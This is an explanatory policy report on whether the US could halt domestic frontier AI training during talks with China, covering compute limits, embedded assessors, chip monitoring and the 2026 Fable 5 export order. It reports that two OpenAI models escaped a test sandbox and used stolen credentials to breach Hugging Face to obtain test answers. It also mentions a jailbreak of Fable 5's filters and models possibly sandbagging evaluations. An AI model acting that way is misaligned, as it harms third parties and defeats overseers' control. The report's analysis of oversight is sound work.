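# Whether a government can hold its private AI developers still during international talks

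## What does it mean to hold AI developers still, and why is it being asked?

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems in the United States, and the government neither owns nor runs them. A president who wants to negotiate limits on AI with a rival such as China can therefore promise only what the companies are willing to do, or what the law lets the government make them do. The companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, also compete with one another for customers, investors and staff. Nuclear arms control had less of this problem because the negotiating governments owned the missiles. One way to make a promise about AI believable is a halt, which is a temporary stop to frontier training that a state imposes on all its domestic developers.

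A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current level of capability, so last year's frontier model may no longer qualify. Training is the computation that creates or improves a model by adjusting an enormous number of numerical settings, often over weeks or months, until the model performs well. Inference is running a finished model to answer users or do other work. Both need compute, or computing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres.

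Training and inference compete for the same chips. Inference brings in revenue, while training is spending on a future product. A government that cut power to the data centres would stop both, and would cut off every business that relies on a model. A halt is meant to stop only training. However, inference inside a laboratory also speeds up training when models do much of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and fear of it lies behind most of the calls to slow down in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic published research in June arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase.

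### Blocking a release, pacing development, halting training

Much of the public argument in 2026 ran together three measures that do quite different things to a company.

When a state blocks a release, the company cannot offer the finished model to customers, but it may go on training the next one. The US government used this kind of control twice in the summer of 2026. As Nolan describes it, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to hold back the general launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access, because officials judged it about as capable as the Anthropic models. But a company may still benefit from a model it cannot sell by running it internally to write code and design experiments.

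A release block would also not have covered one of the AI models behind an incident that alarmed the industry that summer. Two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to breach the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach was an attempt to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving the models. The more capable model was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

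Pacing means slowing frontier development to a chosen rate without stopping it. Nobody has settled how to measure that rate. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists some candidates: model capability thresholds, the allocation of computing power, or the split of a company's resources between serving current models and developing new ones. The choice matters because a cap on computing power would hurt whoever has the most chips, while a capability threshold would hurt whoever has the most capable models.

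A halt stops all frontier training for a time. It is cruder than pacing but easier to negotiate, because two governments that cannot agree on a safe rate of progress might still agree to stop. It also costs the companies far more. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause on the largest training runs. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it. The 2025 call had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. It set no end date for the prohibition, whereas a halt for negotiations is supposed to end when the negotiations do.

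### Before talks, during talks, or under an agreement

The timing of a halt changes what a government needs to impose it. A government might stop its developers before talks open, to show a rival that it is serious or simply that it can stop them. It would then bear the losses alone, with no promise from the other side and no assurance that talks would follow.

A government's position is much easier under a signed agreement. The agreement can define what has to stop, the rival has the same obligations, inspectors may have a right to check, and a legislature can pass a law to implement it. Companies also know the terms, even if they dislike them.

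The case for halting AI development during talks is that the technology under negotiation otherwise keeps changing. A limit that both sides would accept in March may be obsolete by September if the laboratories keep advancing, and each side has a reason to race for a better position before it signs. But no treaty is in force during the talks, so the government has to rely on its existing powers under domestic law. The rival may or may not be holding its own developers back, and nobody can tell the companies at the outset whether the halt will last six weeks or three years.

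### What the companies asked for in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow AI progress deliberately. They wrote that the world lacked those means, that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

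Reported numbers of signatories differ mainly because people kept signing. A copy of the list saved on the day of publication in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The statement's site showed 1,171 soon afterwards. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gave 1,273 on 30 July, Willison (2026) quoted 1,324 on 2 August, and by mid-September Leicht and Singer put the number at nearly 1,400.

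Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, and did not want a pause. They went to the government because of competition between the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. A laboratory loses ground to less cautious rivals if it slows down alone, and gains on the others if it keeps going while they slow down. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development and that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording.

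By September the warnings were sharper. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making a system's goals match what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development. The pause was voluntary, and OpenAI still released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, early that month.

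On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published a longer proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next AI. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which suggested to him that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could, in six to twelve months, take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that researchers can learn this from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them would greatly reduce the risk.

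His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access to its systems similar to an employee's, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever the others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that parts of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
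3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

He said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". This is easy to miss because headlines at the time used "slowdown" and "pause" almost interchangeably. Neither the July statement nor the September essay calls for a government to stop anyone's training. A president who imposed a halt would go well beyond what the industry's own advocates of caution had requested, and could not assume that the July signatories would support it.

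Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, both said they agreed with Amodei. Leaders at Google also backed a coordinated slowdown, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But this agreement may be too weak to support one. Leicht, writing three days after the essay, had seen little substantive engagement with Amodei's ideas from the rest of the industry, and pointed out that some frontier developers were not on board; a single defector would leave almost as much risk as before. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the proposal coming from Anthropic, which by his account was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned why anyone should let the industry police itself. His objection is a reason to want the state in charge of any slowdown, but it does not show whether the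 state could manage one.

### How Washington and Beijing replied

President Trump responded within a day. In Doonbeg, Ireland, on 13 September, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he blamed the predictions of disaster on "negative forces" (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day he called the risks a hoax and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", and described himself as a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government to support coordination, which is much less than a halt, but the president rejected even that. In Garekar's assessment, Congress was divided and inactive.

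The Chinese government also responded coolly. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The essay itself partly explains this reaction, because to Beijing the proposal looked like a request to slow down from the side that meant to stay ahead. Amodei wrote that global pacing would require China's cooperation, but he also urged Washington to sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) sets out these requests next to the Chinese reaction.

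That refusal may not be final. Castillo and Chan (2026) note in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Singer expects the Chinese position to shift if Chinese companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is a forecast, but a reasonable one, because American executives changed their views after much the same experience.

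Meanwhile, Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, their second summit of the year. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) records that the meeting launched a bilateral dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' official announcements, which are nearly identical. Each side agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round due by November (in November, in the Chinese version), and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Americans called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

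The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders were gathering. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails, but does not specify them. It also reports that Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports just before the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The most specific result emerged on 20 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders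 had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government has explained how this would work in practice.

The two governments have agreed on a forum, an incident channel and, according to Bessent, a principle about military decisions. They have not begun the talks on frontier training that a halt would serve, although the September dialogue is an obvious place to start them.

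### Having the power and keeping it in use

If international talks began and a president came to support a halt in frontier training, would the government have the legal power to impose one on every domestic developer? The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June does not settle this, because it involved two finished products from one company. The answer depends on statutes that Congress wrote mostly for other purposes, such as sanctions, wartime production and exports.

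Even if the government had such a power, it might not be able to keep using it until the talks ended. A judge might suspend the order, investors might press for its end, or the president might change course. A government with weak legal powers might hold its developers still for a while with their consent, but the halt would fail if one of them withdrew. Before offering anything in return, Chinese negotiators would have to judge both whether the government had the legal power to impose a halt and how long the halt would last, because a lawful halt of six weeks is of little use in talks that take two years.

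## What would have to stop, and could the state tell that it had?

A halt order has to make clear which of a company's computations are now illegal. An instruction to "stop training frontier models" would be too vague, because many of the jobs a laboratory runs at once improve some model a little. Officials need a target that inspectors can measure. They could restrict large training runs, the share of computing power that goes to research, the use of AI to do AI research, or the researchers themselves.

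### Choosing what to forbid

The best-known target is the size of a training run. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster. If 100,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the cluster runs at 10²⁰ FLOPS and performs 10²⁶ FLOP in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

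Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard threshold for closer government scrutiny of training runs. The largest runs at the time were about that size, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had used a fifth as much compute. Regulators like such thresholds because a company knows before a run starts roughly how much compute it will need, whereas dangerous abilities may show up only once the model exists. A threshold also exempts everyone except the few companies that can afford runs of that size.

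Governments chose 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for reporting and testing, but a halt would make it a limit. That limit would have to count all the computation that went into a model over its life. Otherwise a company could take a finished frontier model, train it further with 90% of the permitted amount, and call that a new, smaller run.

A limit on the share of compute that goes to research also restricts small experiments, which a ceiling on large runs allows. But enforcing it requires inspectors to account for every chip the company uses instead of looking for a few enormous jobs.

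Rules on AI-assisted research would target what seems to be speeding up progress most. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had staff inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If METR is right, an order that limited only training compute would leave the main cause in place.

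The last target is research done by people. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) proposes restricting work that raises general AI capabilities or makes it easier to train a model across scattered sites. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development halted, and thinks governments would need some such restriction to restrain progress for more than a few months. A six-week halt could probably do without one. Governments could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This is easier because fairly few people can advance the frontier, but it would lose much of its value once models did the research themselves.

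### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026, a week after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published draft rules for the United States. *How to pace the US frontier* calls the rules tentative and sets out four options, mostly in order of difficulty.

The simplest option is a pause. Each company would have to spend all its compute on inference for outside customers and leave idle whatever it could not sell, leaving no chips for training. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has better rules ready. Taken literally, the rule would also stop a company's safety experiments and keep its engineers from using the company's own models to write code. One laboratory could get round the pause by becoming a customer of another. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train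 on customers' data or on records of the work their models did for customers. The agreement would also have to cover code.

The next option would require a company to devote at least 70 per cent of its compute to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Most research serves both safety and capability, and a regulator who knows less than the company will struggle to separate them. Auditors would instead check that the company had published its code and results, apart from agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used its safety compute to improve its products would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with every competitor. The group would begin with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raise it if the arrangement produced useful safety work.

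The government would also measure how capable the models were and adjust the shares accordingly. It could use a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests, so auditors would need to inspect the training as well as the scores.

Instead of meeting minimum shares, companies could be required to wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. They could still train new models. The public would then normally get a model before its developer could use it to build a successor, and it would take longer to reach the point where a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. The group expects less resistance to this rule from people who doubt that AI research is about to accelerate itself, because they would expect to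 lose little by it. Auditors would have to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research.

The most ambitious option is a cap on assessed risk. Several outside organisations with employee-level access would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates. The group's illustrative cap is 1 per cent per company per month. Three companies at that limit would reach a combined risk of 40 per cent in about seventeen months. In the group's example, the United States might reduce the risk from 75 per cent at full speed to 40 per cent while staying ahead of China. The group admits that its threshold is enormously high, and notes that aviation regulators allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours.

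The group prefers a risk cap in principle because it rewards safer methods as well as slower work. However, a government could press assessors to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a share of compute that is the same for everyone. Honest assessors also disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but suggested they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two, while the private version of the same report called it plausible that the factor was higher. If the legal limit were two, that judgement would decide whether the company had exceeded it.

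### One company's chips under each rule

Larkfield, an invented company, has 100,000 chips of the kind described above. Before any order, it uses 40,000 to serve customers, 5,000 for safety research and 55,000 for frontier development, which includes training, experiments and running the models that write its code.

| Rule | Customers | Safety research | Frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40,000 | 5,000 | 55,000 |
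| No single run above 10²⁶ FLOP | 40,000 | 5,000 | 55,000, in smaller runs |
| All compute to customers | Up to 100,000, the rest idle | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum shares of 70% and 25% | 70,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| Research only with models nine months old | 40,000 | 5,000 | 55,000, with older AI assistants |
| Cap on assessed risk | Depends on the assessors | Depends on the assessors | Anything from 0 to 55,000 |

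A ceiling on single runs takes no chips away from Larkfield. With 55,000 chips, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks and then start on another model. The minimum shares would leave it 5,000 chips, and the same run would then take about 33 weeks, so the shares would nearly stop large runs without forbidding them. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety work would also advance capabilities, by as much as an additional 5 per cent of compute would. During the introductory phase, when the safety share is only 5 per cent, Larkfield could keep 25,000 chips for frontier work, nearly half of its total.

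Only the rule that sends all compute to customers is a halt. The others are forms of pacing, and they need measurements or judgements that two rival governments would have to argue over. The crude customer-only rule is therefore the most likely choice for a period of talks, even though the people who proposed it like it least as a lasting policy.

### What a training ban would miss

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, it would take between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year from now. Six months would cut the requirement by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7. A limit on training compute that ruled out such a model when the talks began could therefore allow it within months.

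Regulators could lower the ceiling as methods improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest doing so whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less computation. They point out that the European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a vote of the full Parliament. But a lower ceiling brings more companies and smaller clusters under the ban, which gives inspectors more work.

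Models that have already been trained are another gap. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, by Barnett's figures, but a few are enough to run it. A model that can do AI research can keep finding better methods during a halt that permits inference. Deleting the model doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how to prove to an outsider that no copy survives.

Companies could also prepare for the restart by having their models generate worked solutions and other training material in the weeks before a halt. The AI Futures Project regards this and continued human work on making inference more efficient as the two main weaknesses of the pause it proposes. Once the halt ended, a company could immediately train on the stored data with the improved methods, so the halt would delay progress by less than its full length.

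An order that defined training too narrowly could miss post-training, the further rounds in which developers improve a model after first training it on a vast body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, one form of post-training, the model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. These rounds can be very large projects. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to let METR examine misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run so far. The rounds are also hard to police, because a model attempting practice tasks does much the same computation as one answering customers. Even without further training, developers can get better results from some models by letting them reason for longer.

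A developer could split a training run across several clusters, each too small for the inspectors to watch. Barnett notes that frontier companies publish research on how to do this efficiently. A government could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Split training runs are probably a minor worry for a short domestic halt, because the leading companies' chips sit mostly in large, known data centres and many employees would have to keep quiet about a secret run spread over many sites.

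If the order applied only to data centres in the United States, an American company could rent chips in another country and carry on. The order would therefore have to bind the company and its subsidiaries wherever they compute. American inspectors would still need the host government's permission to enter a foreign site, although they could examine the company's records at home.

### Assessors and whistleblowers

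Outside assessors already work inside two of the leading companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to that of employees. The team of six has company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few agreed categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

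METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The dropped check matters more for a halt, because an inspector who enforced minimum shares of compute would depend on that figure.

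A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not hand over the unredacted report. White (2026) accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Chinese negotiators would be in a worse position than the committee, since they would have less reason to trust METR.

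OpenAI followed with narrower terms. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). A Transluce team will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and METR will examine misbehaviour and the systems that monitor for it. None of the four is assigned to account for OpenAI's compute.

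Critics told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

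Even so, access has improved quickly. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Now OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Assessors who work inside a company during development can also see things that testing the finished product would not reveal. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier. A forbidden training run would likewise leave traces in job schedules and code long before anyone released a model.

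The assessors lack authority. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it, and that the two organisations' staff have close social ties. A halt order would have to give inspectors a right of entry that companies cannot withdraw, access to records of all computing jobs, and a duty to report to the government. It would also have to cover every frontier developer. The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but xAI did not take part.

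Employees could fill some of the gaps. The AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, if the penalties for cheating were harsh. This seems plausible for a frontier training run, because many people would have to know about it, and hundreds of employees at these companies have publicly asked for the means to slow down. It would work less well against a few researchers quietly improving an algorithm. A regular programme of government interviews is still only a proposal.

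### Data-centre reports, chips and electricity

When Belfield wrote in 2024, an executive order that is no longer in force required American companies to notify the government of large data centres, frontier training runs and large foreign jobs on their cloud services. Belfield proposed adding detailed but anonymised usage reports and, in time, inspections. Auditors could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared run, though the auditor would learn nothing about the content of its work.

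Chip tracking is at a similar stage. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global registry of advanced chips, identity checks on buyers, and records of each change of ownership. Barnett would add tamper-resistant devices that stop new chips from working unless they confirm their location. For a domestic halt, the government could start with just the biggest data centres and chip suppliers' sales records, because a few factories make almost all advanced AI chips and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Officials could use a registry to locate chips, but not to detect whether a permitted chip was doing forbidden work.

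Electricity use has the same limitation. Power readings and satellite images can reveal an undeclared data centre or show that one has shut down. But if the halt permits inference, the machines keep running, and a site secretly training a model may draw about as much power as one serving customers. Power readings become strong evidence only if the government orders the chips switched off. Barnett treats this as a last resort, with inspectors checking that the hardware has no power.

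Hardware monitoring is meant to distinguish training from inference. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data continually, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer by itself. Devices that record traffic on a data centre's internal network might detect this difference. Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe chips that stop after a set number of operations or work only with a current licence. They concede that such hardware changes are not ready for use, and Barnett says that monitoring still has to advance beyond prototypes.

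The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors backed by government enforcement would be enough inside one country, and the more elaborate hardware matters mainly for agreements between states. That seems right for a short halt. A government can question a company's staff, seize its records and punish its executives if they lie, but it can't do any of this to a foreign power. But the rival country in the talks would have to trust the American inspectors' findings.

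### Why export controls do not reach the data centre

The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but blocking those sales gives it no control over what American companies run on their own chips in the United States. Export controls cover transfers to other countries and to foreign persons. They can affect a model that foreigners have access to, as happened with Anthropic in June. But a company exports nothing when it buys chips from an American supplier and uses them in Texas to train a model for its own American staff. Blocking sales to China may also leave more chips for American buyers.

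Belfield suggests letting only developers that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. That would be a new domestic rule and would mainly affect future purchases, whereas a halt during talks concerns chips that companies already have. To control how companies use those chips, the government needs a power over domestic industry, which the Defense Production Act may or may not provide.

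## What happened when Washington forced an AI company to withdraw its models?

The US government has come closest to halting an AI developer by using export controls. For eighteen days in June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and Anthropic shut both off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

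### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. The public got Fable 5, which had filters to block dangerous requests about hacking. Anyone who got completely past those filters would in effect have Mythos 5.

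Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way past some of the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned to give the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Both models were still running when the deadline passed.

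The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. as an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic sent or released either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. A foreign person is a company incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a bank in Paris, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own engineers on temporary visas.

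The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access to the affected models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, he said the jailbreak gave users a working "cyber weapon" and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

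Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases in the industry. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had simply asked the questions that people defending a system ask.

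Whether this is a good defence depends on what the government is trying to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes restricting models that give an adversary something new from restricting any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's evidence is a strong answer under the first policy but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks the broader policy is more defensible than its critics admit, because no government can take an ability back once it has spread. But a government that followed this policy consistently would have had to restrict the other models too. An official told Axios that the administration saw no such threat in those models because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

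The public evidence favors Anthropic's case about this particular jailbreak, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The company says the Commerce Department's testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its own assessment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

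Some observers suspected that a grudge was behind the forced withdrawal. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. A federal judge ruled in August that the designation was illegal punishment for criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). An appeals court in Washington later sided with the Pentagon in a related case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

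### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

The government and the company negotiated daily. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. His letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, said Anthropic had promised to cooperate with officials on protocols, standards and the release of its models. The letter gave no further detail, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when a third letter ended the requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick explained publicly that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

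Anthropic's one technical change was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The company also made four commitments, partly continuing work it already did with the government:

- Government testers get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
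- Anthropic tells officials promptly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and compute for joint security research.
- It works towards a common, voluntary standard for the industry.

Steptoe, a law firm, describes the return as conditional on undertakings of this kind. None of them limits what Anthropic may train.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department applies through the Export Administration Regulations. The department has fairly often sent is-informed letters to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular customers, and according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, nobody had seen one that covered all foreigners worldwide.

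Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department some factual basis for finding such a risk. But it knows of no precedent for using that provision against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

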